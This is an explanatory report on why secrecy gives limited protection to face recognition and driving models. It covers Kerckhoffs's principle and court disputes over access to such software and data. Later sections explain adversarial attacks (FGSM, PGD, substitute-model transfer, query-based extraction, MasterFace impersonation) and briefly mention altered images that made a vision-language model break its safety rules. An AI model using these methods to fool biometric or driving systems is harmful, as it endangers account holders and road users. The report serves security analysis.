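# Security risks of face recognition and autonomous driving systems that rely on hidden models

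## How the two systems work and what it means for a model to be hidden

Face recognition systems identify people by comparing images of faces. Automated driving systems use cameras and other sensors to steer, brake and accelerate a car, or to help a driver do so. Both depend on neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour comes from numbers that a computer adjusts during training on example images. Engineers call a trained network a model. Its architecture is the number, type, size and order of its layers, which are the successive stages of calculation. Its weights are the numbers learned in training.

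Most companies that sell these systems keep their models secret for commercial reasons. This secrecy is also expected to provide part of the systems' safety, because it is harder to fool a face matcher or make a car misread a sign without access to the model. How much harder depends on where the models sit in each system and what else the attacker can see.

### From a face to a yes or no

When a customer logs in to a banking app with her face, the camera takes a picture, and a first network, the detector, locates the face and a few landmarks such as the eyes and nose. Software then rotates and scales the image so that the landmarks fall in standard positions. Kilany and Mahfouz (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense*, report that this alignment raised the accuracy of FaceNet, an influential face network, from 98.87% to 99.63%,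 which removed about two thirds of its errors.

Before it accepts the customer, the app should also run liveness detection, a check that a real person is in front of the camera. The check may ask her to turn her head, or it may use a separate model trained to spot a photograph or a screen. In *Face Recognition* (2026), Patrick Grother of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats attack detection as an addition to the matching chain. The separation matters because the matcher only measures how alike two faces are. A sharp photograph of the right person should pass, so the liveness check has to stop it.

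The aligned image then goes to the recognition model, which turns it into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the face. *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (2026) traces how a surveillance system reduces about 2 million pixel values in the scene to 12,544 pixels of aligned face, then to 512 numbers, and finally to a single score. Training pushes the embeddings of one person's photographs toward the same direction, and those of different people toward different directions. When the customer enrolled, the system stored such an embedding as her template. A 512-number template takes up about 2 kilobytes, according to *City Sentinel* (2026), which presents a design for city surveillance.

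To compare the new embedding *x* with the stored template *y*, many systems compute their cosine similarity:

$$S = \frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\| \, \|y\|}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom divides by the lengths of both lists, so only their directions affect the score. The toy two-number embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), for example, score 24 divided by 25, or 0.96. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a higher score means a closer match, as *Continuous Face Authentication on Mobile and Desktop Platforms* (2026) explains for a system that locks a device when its owner's face is no longer in view.

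The last element is a cut-off score, the decision threshold. *City Sentinel* uses 0.35, a value chosen by experiment. This is stricter than it looks, because two unrelated directions in a 512-dimensional space are almost always close to perpendicular, which gives a score near zero.

### Thresholds, errors and searches

The system's owner sets the threshold, which Grother describes as a matter of policy. The threshold determines two error rates. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that score at or above the threshold. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons of the same person that score below it. A higher threshold lowers the false match rate and raises the false non-match rate.

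For a phone, NIST's *A Tale of Two Errors* suggests that one false match in 10,000 might be a good setting. Apple claims a rate of about one in a million for Face ID. However, a stricter setting rejects more genuine users. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* covers a test of more than 350 algorithms. Iris ID's algorithm ranked 112th in a category of border photographs, where it failed to match about 1.1% of genuine pairs at one false match in a million.

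These false match rates measure accidental matches between photographs of people who were not trying to resemble anybody, so they are a poor guide to how often an attacker who chooses or alters the image would succeed. They are also averages, and the rate can differ widely between groups. Grother shows results for one algorithm with a nominal rate of about 1 in 33,000. When men aged 20 to 35 were compared with men from their own part of the world, the rate ranged from about 1 in 24,000 to about 1 in 1,550, depending on the region. An impostor of the same sex, age and origin as the victim can therefore have a much better chance of being accepted than the nominal rate implies.

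So far the system has checked one claimed identity, which specialists call verification or one-to-one comparison. Identification is different: the system searches a gallery of enrolled people for anyone who matches. Suppose the false match rate is 1 in 100,000 and the gallery holds one million people. Each search then produces, on average,

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{100{,}000} = 10$$

false matches. A threshold that is perfectly serviceable for logging in is useless here. The chance of at least one false match in a gallery of *N* people is 1 − (1 − FMR)^N, where FMR is the false match rate, and in this example it exceeds 99.99%. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* derives the formula and adds that simple multiplication approximates this chance only when the false match rate is far below 1/*N*. At one in a billion, for instance, about one search in a thousand would go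 wrong. A significant minority of search algorithms do not work by making *N* separate comparisons, and for them NIST has to measure the rate directly.

The two uses also attract different attackers. Someone breaking into an account wants a high similarity score against one particular template, while someone avoiding a watch list wants a low score against their own template. A strict threshold therefore helps the person avoiding the watch list.

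### From a camera frame to the brakes

A driving system begins with perception, in which a detector network takes a camera frame and outputs a list of objects, each with a type, a position in the image and a confidence score. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) examined the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States and found direct evidence that cars from at least 13 of them read traffic signs through a windscreen camera. Detectors come in two main families. One-stage designs such as YOLO find and classify objects in a single pass and are fast, while two-stage designs such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions and then classify them, and have a reputation for accuracy.

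An autonomous driving system does not rely much on any single camera frame. At 50 km/h, a car covers the last 70 metres to a sign in about five seconds, during which a camera running at 30 frames a second photographs the sign some 150 times. Tracking software links the detections from frame to frame, so the system does not lose track of a pedestrian when the detector misses her once. Ordinary tracking typically retains a detection for less than three seconds, but Wang and colleagues found that commercial sign readers commonly keep a detected sign's type and location in memory until the car has passed it, however long that takes. An attacker who wants to hide a sign from such a reader must therefore defeat the detector at every moment when it could register the sign, while one who wants to create a false sign may need to succeed only once.

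The next stage, prediction, estimates where other road users will be over the coming seconds. Planning chooses a path and a speed, and control turns these into steering, braking and acceleration. Many ordinary cars automate only the earlier part of this sequence. They display the speed limit on the dashboard and leave prediction, planning and control to the driver.

Engineers can build this chain in several ways. A modular system has separate stages, each of which produces a result that a person could inspect, such as a list of objects or a planned path. Some stages may be neural networks and others hand-written rules. An end-to-end system uses a network trained to turn sensor data into a path or a steering command, without a fixed list of objects in between. Vision-language models are large networks trained on images and text. They can take camera images and a written instruction and produce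 a description of the scene, a decision in words or a proposed path.

The design affects what happens when a model is fooled. In a modular car, a misread sign changes how the car drives only if later components fail to catch the error. A map may already contain the correct speed limit, for example, or a rule may reject a stop sign in the middle of a motorway. An end-to-end network may have no such check unless its developers add one outside it. But an outsider studying an end-to-end system sees only what the car finally does, and so has fewer clues about why.

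### What a company can hide, and from whom

A company can hide a model's architecture, weights, training data and thresholds, along with the surrounding code that, for example, aligns faces, applies liveness rules or remembers road signs. It can also limit which outputs people see. A face recognition service may return an exact similarity score, only a yes or no, or nothing visible to the person at the camera. A car's outputs are harder to conceal because anyone who buys or rents one can watch the dashboard and feel the brakes.

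A model's architecture is usually easier to discover than its weights. Adnan Siraj Rakin, a computer scientist at Binghamton University, points out in the blog Computer Architecture Today that most practical applications use some version of a model from an existing pool, so finding the architecture is often a matter of recognising which model it is. Wang and colleagues knew of no effective general way to reverse-engineer the weights of commercial sign readers.

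Researchers sort attackers by what they know:

- **White-box** access means that the attacker knows the whole model, architecture and weights.
- **Grey-box** access means that the attacker knows part of it, for example the architecture without the weights.
- **Black-box** access means that the attacker knows only what goes in and what comes out.

Authors draw the boundaries between these categories slightly differently. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a NIST taxonomy of attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), includes the training data in white-box knowledge, and would class an attacker who has the weights but not the data as grey-box. Kilany and Mahfouz use "semi-white-box" for an attack that needs the target model only while the attacker trains a generator of false inputs. Black-box access also covers a wide range. An attacker who can submit a million images and read exact scores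 is much better placed than one who gets a single attempt at a border gate.

The main use of this knowledge is to make adversarial examples, which are inputs altered on purpose so that a model gets them wrong. For instance, a few black and white stickers on a stop sign can lead a model to classify it as a speed limit sign, while a human driver still sees a stop sign.

With white-box access, an attacker can calculate from the weights which alterations will work best. This needs no training data, so the narrower definition of white-box is sufficient for most purposes. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical kind, but justify white-box testing as a way to measure a system against the worst case. A defender who tests only against black-box attacks is assuming that the model will stay secret.

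### Kerckhoffs's principle, and why a model makes a poor key

In cryptography, the accepted answer to this problem dates from 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch professor of German in Paris, published a set of rules for military ciphers. Under the rule now called Kerckhoffs's principle, a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Armies lose equipment and people talk, so the design will eventually leak, but a key is short and its owners can change it in minutes. A company can still keep its design confidential as an extra layer of protection, as long as the system would be secure without it.

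A company whose security depends on hidden weights is in effect using the model as a key, but a model makes a poor key. A modern encryption key takes up 32 bytes. MobileFaceNet, a compact face network made for phones, has roughly a million weights and takes up about four megabytes, and larger models take up hundreds of megabytes or more. A manufacturer can give each device its own key so that one theft exposes only one device, but the same model normally goes into every phone that runs the app or every car of a series, so whoever extracts it from one has it for all of them. A company that runs face recognition on its own servers avoids this particular exposure. A car maker mostly cannot move its models to a server, because the car has to brake without waiting for a network connection.

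Replacing a model is also slow, because the company must train, test and distribute the new one. In face recognition, old templates generally do not work with a new embedding model, so the operator has to recompute them from stored photographs or ask people to enrol again. Unlike a properly generated new key, which has nothing in common with the old one, a new model may be vulnerable to the same attacks as its predecessor. Vassilev and colleagues note that some image alterations deceive networks of several different architectures, which suggests that models trained for the same task learn similar boundaries between categories.

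Perhaps the most important difference between a hidden model and a secret key is that an approximate copy of the model can still be useful to an attacker, while a key with a few wrong digits decrypts nothing. Rakin argues in Computer Architecture Today that recovering a large model exactly is practically impossible, but that attackers only need a copy that gives the same outputs on the inputs they care about. Ordinary use of the model provides material for such a copy because every answer reveals something about how the model behaves, whereas using a sound cipher does not reveal its key.

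A face cannot serve as the key to a face recognition system, because a key has to be secret and replaceable and a face is neither. Grother rates facial images as easy to obtain, from social media, company websites or a photograph taken in public. A driving system has even less that could serve as a key, because it has to respond correctly to whatever stands beside the road, where anybody can put something.

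## Why companies keep these models secret, and who objects

Companies hide most of these models mainly to protect their commercial value, and would do so even if nobody ever attacked them. A competitor who obtains the weights gets the product of years of data collection and training by copying a file. Washington Post reporters Thadani and Siddiqui write in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has suggested the company would be "worth basically zero" without its Full Self-Driving software.

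In March 2026 the South Korean university KAIST announced that a team including its researchers had worked out the structure of hidden models from a chip's electromagnetic signals. KAIST's *AI Blueprints Stolen with a Single Antenna... Countermeasures Also Proposed* says that AI from smartphone face recognition to autonomous vehicles "has long been protected as a 'black box'". Nanowerk's *Single antenna can steal AI model blueprints through walls* (2026), which covers the same work, calls such models core assets of the industries that use them.

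Both accounts treat the theft of a model as a commercial loss and a security threat. It can be both, but a rough copy that is useless to a competitor may be enough for an attacker. A company may therefore keep its commercial advantage and still lose the security benefit of secrecy.

Many companies cannot publish their model because another company owns it. A bank may license its face matcher from a specialist firm, and a car maker may buy a windscreen camera with the perception model already installed. Such contracts commonly forbid the buyer to reverse-engineer or share the software. The buyer may then know little about the model beyond the error rates the supplier quotes.

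Companies also keep these models secret to protect privacy. Face recognition models learn from photographs of real people, and driving models learn from recordings of real streets. A trained network can retain traces of this material, so publishing its weights could expose it. Secrecy reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because a model's answers can also leak information. Keeping the training data secret also lets a company avoid explaining where it got the photographs.

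### What secrecy adds against an attacker

The last reason for secrecy is that companies believe attackers do worse when they do not know the model. This is true to a point. Somebody who lacks the weights has to build or find a substitute model, prepare the attack on it, and hope that it works on the real target. This takes enough time and skill to stop most pranksters. It also leads to more failed attempts, any of which may alert the operator.

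How much those extra failures protect the system depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. The formula for false matches in a gallery applies here too. If each of *k* independent attempts succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose, for illustration, that an altered face image succeeds 80% of the time when the attacker knows the matcher and 5% of the time when he does not. If the account locks after three attempts, secrecy cuts his overall chance from about 99% to about 14%. If he can try fifty times, he has about a 92% chance of success even without knowing the model, so secrecy adds little protection.

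Real attempts are not independent. An image that has failed once will probably fail again, which helps the defender, but an attacker who sees an exact similarity score can improve the image after every try. The limit on attempts largely disappears on the road, because each passing car is another opportunity for an altered sign to work. An attacker who does not care which car is affected needs only one to misread the sign. He can also buy or rent the same model of car and practice in private, where failures alert nobody.

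Another argument for secrecy is that a company can release its weights later but cannot take them back once they are public.

A security engineer can accept all of this and still object to counting secrecy when deciding whether a system is safe enough, because nobody can measure how much secrecy is left. A thief who copies a model leaves the original on the server, so the company may go on relying on a secret it no longer has. Kerckhoffs's principle suggests asking whether the system would still be acceptable if its weights were already public. If not, customers' safety depends on no copy leaking from any employee, supplier or device that holds one.

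Secrecy also stops independent researchers who respect licences and terms of service from examining the model, but it does less to stop thieves, who ignore those terms.

Advocates of open software want companies to publish everything, so that outsiders can find faults and developers can fix them. This argument is weaker for neural networks than for ordinary code. A programmer can often fix a faulty line in an afternoon, but a weakness to an adversarial patch is much harder to fix, because retraining the model to resist that patch may leave it vulnerable to another. Publishing the weights therefore helps attackers immediately but may not help defenders. A company can get much of the benefit of outside scrutiny by giving selected testers the whole model under contract. For a model with known weaknesses, this seems better than publishing it, provided that the testers are free to report any faults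 they find.

### How much is already public

Attackers can practise with white-box access to a model that drives real cars on public roads, and they do not need to steal it. The American company comma.ai publishes openpilot, driver-assistance software that can steer, brake and accelerate hundreds of types of ordinary car. The trained driving model comes with the code, under a licence that allows commercial use, and comma.ai makes its money by selling the device that runs it.

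The Chinese company Baidu has published code for its Apollo driving platform since 2017, under a licence that permits commercial use. Apollo is modular, so outsiders can study how its perception, prediction and planning stages fit together. However, they cannot tell from the public code which models Baidu's robotaxis run today.

In January 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA launched Alpamayo, a family of open models for driving. The first has about ten billion weights and produces a planned path and an explanation in words. NVIDIA presents it mainly as a teacher model, which developers adapt and use to train smaller models that fit in a car. A car maker that does this may keep its own model secret, but anyone can download the original. The car maker would have to test how well attacks on the original transfer to its own model.

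The best-known public source of face recognition code and trained models is InsightFace, an open project. Many of its models use ArcFace, a training method that Jiankang Deng and colleagues published in 2018. ArcFace forces the embeddings of different people apart by a fixed angle. The project's code is free for commercial use, but its trained models are free only for non-commercial research, and companies need a separate licence to use them in products.

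Vendors seldom disclose what their software is built on, so it is hard to tell how many commercial products contain these models or their descendants. A face matcher that returns only a yes or no also gives customers little to compare. Commercial licences show that the developers expect such use, but not how common it is. An attacker can try the popular public models first and see whether the attack works, without knowing the exact share.

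### A defendant asks how the software found him

Secrecy also affects people who aren't trying to attack these systems. On 29 November 2019 a man robbed a shop in West New York, New Jersey, and hit an employee with a pistol. State investigators ran a still from the surveillance footage through face recognition and found no match. Detectives then sent the footage to the New York police, where an officer chose a different still, searched again and offered Francisco Arteaga as a "possible match". The employee and the shop's manager each picked his photograph from a set of six.

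Arteaga's lawyers asked for thirteen items, including the software's name, version, source code and error rates; the original photograph and any edited versions; the ranked list of candidates with their scores; details of the database; and the analyst's notes and qualifications. Prosecutors supplied the matched photograph and the candidate list. In May 2022, the trial judge refused to order them to hand over the rest, reasoning that the software had merely produced a photograph for the witnesses to consider and that their identifications had justified the arrest.

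The New Jersey Appellate Division reversed that decision in *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023). The judges observed that if the software had picked the wrong man, the witnesses would have been looking at a set of photographs that did not include the robber. Without the information, Arteaga could not properly challenge the investigation or suggest that another candidate was guilty, which would deprive him of due process. The court did not exclude the witnesses' identifications. EFF, an American digital rights group, welcomed the ruling as "a victory for transparency".

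The ruling was less dramatic on trade secrets, because the prosecutors never argued that the software's owner had a right to keep it confidential. They said Arteaga should subpoena the information himself. More than a year passed between the refusal and the reversal, and a judge had ordered Arteaga held in jail until trial, according to Route Fifty's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency to cops' use* (2024).

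Three years later, the New Jersey Supreme Court addressed confidential software in *State v. Tybear Miles*. Police investigating a fatal shooting in Jersey City had run face searches on a photograph from an Instagram profile, and one search placed Miles eighth on a list of ten. His lawyer copied the thirteen requests from Arteaga's case, and the trial judge granted them all. Justice Fasciale (2026), writing for a unanimous court, rejected the use of the thirteen items as a fixed checklist. Prosecutors still had to identify the tools they had used, including the software's maker, version and key performance figures. They also had to disclose how they had used those tools, including the original and edited photographs. The court expected a fair trial to require at least this basic information in most cases.

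The court treated source code and other proprietary information differently. Whoever wants to keep this information secret must first show good cause. The defendant must then show a "particularized need" for it. The judge weighs, among other things, any expert evidence, how specific the request is, and whether restricting who sees the material would protect the company. The trial judge had done none of this, so the court reversed that part of the order but left Miles free to request the material again. His lawyer had told the court that he did not know how helpful the code would be.

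The police chiefs' association wanted disclosure of source code to be rare, while the state's public defender stressed the need to know exactly which tools the police had used and how. The ruling gives each side much of what it asked for, and the division makes technical sense. A neural network's source code reveals little about how it treats a particular face, because its behaviour depends mostly on the weights. An expert would probably learn more by running the same software on the same photograph, then on slightly different versions of it. The settings matter as well. Michael King, a biometrics expert who submitted a brief, explained that police may set a low threshold so that the candidate list is always full. An innocent person can then appear on the list simply because the software fills every place.

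Publishing the model would not have shown where the search results in Miles's case came from. The prosecutors supplied four pages of results, but the New Jersey State Police had no record of any request, and the public defender said their source was "very unclear."

### The missing crash data in the Tesla trial

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 100 km/h and hit a parked vehicle that Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside. The crash killed Benavides Leon and seriously injured Angulo.

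After a crash, a Tesla normally packages its camera and vehicle data into a "snapshot" and sends it to the company. Engineers can turn the snapshot into a video showing what the car detected and planned to do. The snapshot records the model's outputs in a single incident and does not contain the secret a competitor would want. Benavides Leon's family and Angulo, who sued Tesla, began asking for the snapshot in May 2023. Tesla told them it had camera footage and logs but no snapshot.

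In 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. According to Thadani and Siddiqui, their lawyers then flew in a hacker known online as greentheonly, who had spent years taking Autopilot computers apart. In a Starbucks near Miami airport, he opened a forensic copy of the computer's memory and within minutes found data marked for deletion, along with confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot moments after the crash. Alan Moore, the forensic engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, told the jury that Tesla's engineers had said the recovery was impossible, "yet it was done by people outside Tesla". Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* (2025) reports his testimony, but its accusation of deliberate concealment goes further than the judge's finding.

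Tesla admitted that the snapshot had been on its servers all along. It said that staff had searched two indexes that normally identify a car's data, found nothing in either, and concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot. Its lawyer, Joel Smith, called the company "clumsy" and said that it had no reason to hide evidence that helped its case. The plaintiffs alleged that Tesla had misled a police investigator and tried to delete the data. Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida found negligence in her *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), but was "not persuaded that Tesla willfully withheld information or deliberately attempted to destroy evidence". She refused to decide the case against Tesla as a punishment, but ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' costs of obtaining and testing the data.

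The reconstructed video showed the car detecting a vehicle about 52 metres ahead and a pedestrian at about 35 metres, or roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds away at 100 km/h. The planned path ran straight through the parked vehicle. Moore also testified that the car's map data marked the area as restricted for automatic steering, yet Autopilot stayed on. The plaintiffs argued that the system had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending. Tesla argued that the same video proved McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching. The jury could assess these arguments without access to the model's weights.

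In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. In its motion for a new trial, Tesla (2025) argued that the plaintiffs had used the data dispute to inflame the jury, and noted that one of the plaintiffs' experts had publicly linked the punitive damages to a "cover up". Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, as reported in Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

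Tesla then appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. In July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and three other business groups supported Tesla in *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), warning that such verdicts will deter companies from developing safety technology. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to the Chamber's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026).

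Some coverage has confused the finding on intent with one from another case. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* attributes a finding of "willful" violations to the Benavides trial judge in October 2025. That finding came from Michael A. Robinson, a Florida state judge who sanctioned Tesla for disregarding two court orders in a separate wrongful death suit, as Electrek had reported.

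The outsiders succeeded because they could copy the memory of the Autopilot computer, and a thief looking for the models would want the same access. The models and the driving record are different data, so Tesla could in principle protect the models and still let crash victims read the record. But greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has been tightening access to the crash data, and that he could not recover it if the same accident happened today.

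## Attacking a hidden model through a substitute

An attacker who cannot copy a model from a car computer's memory can prepare the attack on a model he owns, or learn about the hidden model from its outputs. Both methods approximate a calculation that anyone with the weights can do easily.

### The calculation when the weights are known

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong its answer is for a given image. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to increase the loss. The gradient of the loss, written ∇L, tells him how fast the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a very simple way to use it, the fast gradient sign method:

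$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

Here *x* is the original image and *x'* is the altered one. The sign function keeps only whether each entry is positive or negative, so every pixel becomes brighter or darker by the same small amount ε.

A toy logistic regression model with two inputs computes a score *z* = 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 0.5 and turns it into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−z). For the input (0.2, 0.7), the score is 0.2 and the probability is 55%, so the model outputs yes. If yes is correct, the attacker increases the loss by lowering the score, reducing *x*₁, which has a positive weight, and raising *x*₂, which has a negative weight. Changing each input by ε = 0.1 gives (0.1, 0.8), which lowers the score to −0.1 and the probability to 47.5%, so the model now outputs no.

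Each input moved by 0.1, but the score moved by 0.3 because the effects add up. In an image they add up over thousands of pixels. Suppose a model of the same kind takes the 12,544 pixels of an aligned face as input, and every weight is 0.1 or −0.1. An attacker who knows which way to push each pixel can shift the score by 12.5 by changing each one by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1. That is enough to turn a 99.9% yes into less than 0.5%. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and typically shift the score by only about 0.1.

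Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a logistic regression model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. With ε = 0.25, its error rate rose to 99%. Deep networks are more complicated because the best direction changes as the image changes. Attackers therefore take many small steps and recalculate the gradient after each one, a method called projected gradient descent:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\left(x_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t))\right)$$

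The step size is α, and Π_ε returns any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value to that limit. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) presents this as a more powerful attack than the single-step one. Against a face matcher, the attacker can replace the loss with the similarity score and raise or lower it.

### Two ways to work without the weights

An attacker who lacks the hidden model's weights cannot calculate its gradient, but can use the gradient of a downloaded or trained substitute model instead. Preparing the attack this way requires no queries to the target, so the target's operator sees no sign of the attack until it is launched.

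The other way is to estimate the gradient from the target's answers. The attacker changes the image slightly, submits it, and sees whether the score goes up or down. Changing one pixel at a time would take more than 12,000 queries per step for an aligned face, so practical methods change many pixels at once. These methods still usually need 1,000 to 100,000 queries per image, according to *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025). If the target answers only yes or no, most small changes don't alter the answer, so the attacker first has to find images on the border between the two answers.

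Attackers can combine the methods by starting with a substitute and then refining the attack with a few queries to the hidden model. *DP-TRAE* (2025) reports a 92% success rate for this approach against Baidu's object recognition service. Many of the 50 test images fooled the service before the attack reached its query limit, so the substitute contributed more to the attack than the queries did.

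Substitutes alone have also worked well on commercial services. In *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement* (2025), three methods fooled the Baidu and Aliyun image services between 74% and 86% of the time. The tests used only 50 images, so each figure has a margin of error of roughly ten points. *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) reports a success rate of up to 92.5% against Alibaba's service, but a weaker method reached only 11.6% there, or 31.1% with the paper's improvement. How well hiding a model protects it therefore depends heavily on the attack, and a company that tests only a weak one will overestimate its protection.

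These services recognise objects, and any wrong answer was enough for the attacker. Forcing one particular wrong answer is much harder. In *Everywhere Attack* (2025), a basic attack prepared on two ordinary image networks produced the chosen answer on three transformer models, a different family of networks, in less than 3% of cases on average. The paper's improved method raised this to between 7.5% and 9.4%. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign may accept any error, but someone breaking into a bank account through face recognition has to match one particular customer.

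### Why attacks transfer, and when they fail

The toy face model helps explain transfer. If a substitute gives the attacker the right direction for every pixel, the score moves by 12.5. If it is right for only four pixels in five, the errors cancel part of the effect, but the score still moves by 7.5, which is enough to change the answer. The substitute only has to be right more often than chance, by a margin that depends on how confident the target is and how large a change the attacker can make without detection.

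An image altered to fool a substitute model often fools the hidden target too, because models trained for the same task tend to learn from similar data and draw similar boundaries between categories. However, *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability via Component-Wise Transformation* (2025) shows that two models can give the same answer while relying on different parts of the image. An attack that changes only the parts that matter to the substitute may therefore have little effect on the target. Attackers try to avoid this by varying the image while computing the attack or by attacking several substitutes at once.

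Attacks transfer even more easily when the substitute and the target share pretrained parts. Training a large vision network from scratch is expensive, so developers often download a backbone, the part of a network that turns an image into useful features, and add a few layers of their own. Arakelyan and colleagues trained 352 models from 21 public backbones and made about 20,000 comparisons between substitutes and targets. An attack that used only the public backbone came close to white-box performance. On average, it was at least as effective as an attack by someone who knew everything about the target's training but didn't have its weights.

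The same study found that substitutes worked much worse when the developer had retrained all of the target's weights instead of only the last layers. It also claims that the backbone attack beats strong query attacks, but it allowed those only 10 queries per image, far fewer than the number it cites as usual. The tests used small images, pets and flowers, so the exact rates may not carry over to faces or roads. A company that builds a secret face matcher on a public model is still clearly at risk, because an attacker can download the public model that makes up much of the matcher.

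Transfer can also fail badly. *RobustBlack* (2024) compared black-box attacks on two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. Most attacks succeeded between 44% and 99.9% of the time on the ordinary version, but the reported rates were about 1% to 4% on a version trained to resist attacks.

An attacker may overcome some of this resistance by choosing a better substitute. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, tested models hardened by adversarial training, which trains a model to classify altered images correctly. Hardened targets averaged 48% accuracy against attacks prepared on ordinary substitutes, but only 13% against attacks prepared on hardened ones. Both figures include images that the targets would have misclassified without an attack, and the attack could change each pixel by up to 16 of its 255 brightness steps. But the difference between the two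 figures comes from the choice of substitute, and anyone can download hardened models, including the ones from this study.

Vision-language models may be harder to attack in this way. Researchers had altered images to make one such model break its safety rules, but could not get those images to work on another. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) proposes that attacks transfer when they act on the input that models share, but not when they exploit a model's own internal representation. Its experiments also produced image attacks that transferred, so the earlier failures do not guarantee that a hidden model is safe.

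An attacker can rarely tell whether a particular image will work, even when the average success rate is high. Arakelyan and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Katzir and Elovici that found this nearly impossible to predict reliably. The uncertainty matters most when the attacker gets only one attempt.

### Rebuilding a model from its answers

An attacker can also use the target's answers to build the substitute. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed that some simple models give themselves away completely. Suppose the two-input model from before is hidden behind a service that returns probabilities. The attacker submits three inputs and converts each probability *p* into its log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which undoes the last step of the model and recovers the score:

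| Input | Probability returned | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 |

The first row gives the offset, 0.5. Setting the first input to 1 adds 2 to the score, so the first weight is 2. Setting the second input to 1 subtracts 1, so the second weight is −1, and the attacker now has the whole model.

A logistic model with *d* inputs has *d* weights and one offset, so *d* + 1 well-chosen queries are enough to copy it, however much data the owner used to train it. Tramèr and colleagues used 650 queries to copy a handwritten-digit recognition model hosted on Amazon's machine learning service. The attack took 70 seconds and cost seven cents, and the copy agreed with the original on every input they tested. They had trained the target in their own account but could access it only through the service's ordinary interface.

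They also copied a simple face recognition model, with no hidden layers, that identified 40 people. It had 412,160 unknown parameters, and 41,216 queries produced a copy whose probabilities differed from the original's by roughly a thousandth. For small networks with one hidden layer, about 5,400 queries on average produced copies that agreed with the originals more than 99.9% of the time.

Deep networks have so many weights, and so many different sets of weights can produce nearly the same answers, that an attacker usually gives up on recovering the original and trains a substitute to imitate it. The attacker collects images, submits them to the target, and uses its answers as training labels. Still, *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) notes that researchers have used queries to recover some of the exact weights of commercial language models.

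Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) distinguish three measures of a substitute in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*. Accuracy is how often the substitute gives the right answer, and fidelity is how often it gives the same answer as the target, right or wrong. Two models that are each 90% accurate may agree on only 80% of images if they err on different ones. Transferability is how often adversarial examples made for the substitute also fool the target. An attacker mainly needs transferability, and moderate fidelity may be enough for that. Tramèr and colleagues describe early work by Nicolas Papernot and others in which substitutes that agreed with the target about 80% of the time produced attacks that transferred with high probability.

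The research does not support a single figure for how many queries it takes to copy a modern face or driving model to a given fidelity. Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed 47 papers on copying image classifiers and found that only a small fraction could be compared with each other, because the papers assumed different knowledge of the training data and different kinds of output, and many reported too few measures. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026), which tests a way of protecting sensitive inputs, notes that fidelity means little without the number of queries behind it. Its own test allowed 500 queries, and a model that resists copying at that number may not resist at 50,000.

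### What a face service and a car give away

To extract a model by querying it, an attacker needs an interface that accepts their inputs, allows enough queries, and returns outputs they can record. Cloud face recognition services sell this access to anyone with a credit card. A bank or office that uses such a service may show its customers only a yes or no, but an attacker can open an account with the same supplier and get the match scores there.

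In *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks*, Paik, Hwang and colleagues (2026) submitted pairs of their own face images to a service and collected the similarity scores. Enough of these scores reveal how the embeddings are arranged relative to one another. They do not reveal the orientation of the whole arrangement, but this does not matter because rotating all the embeddings together leaves the similarity scores unchanged. The researchers could then search for a small set of artificial faces that would each match as many people as possible.

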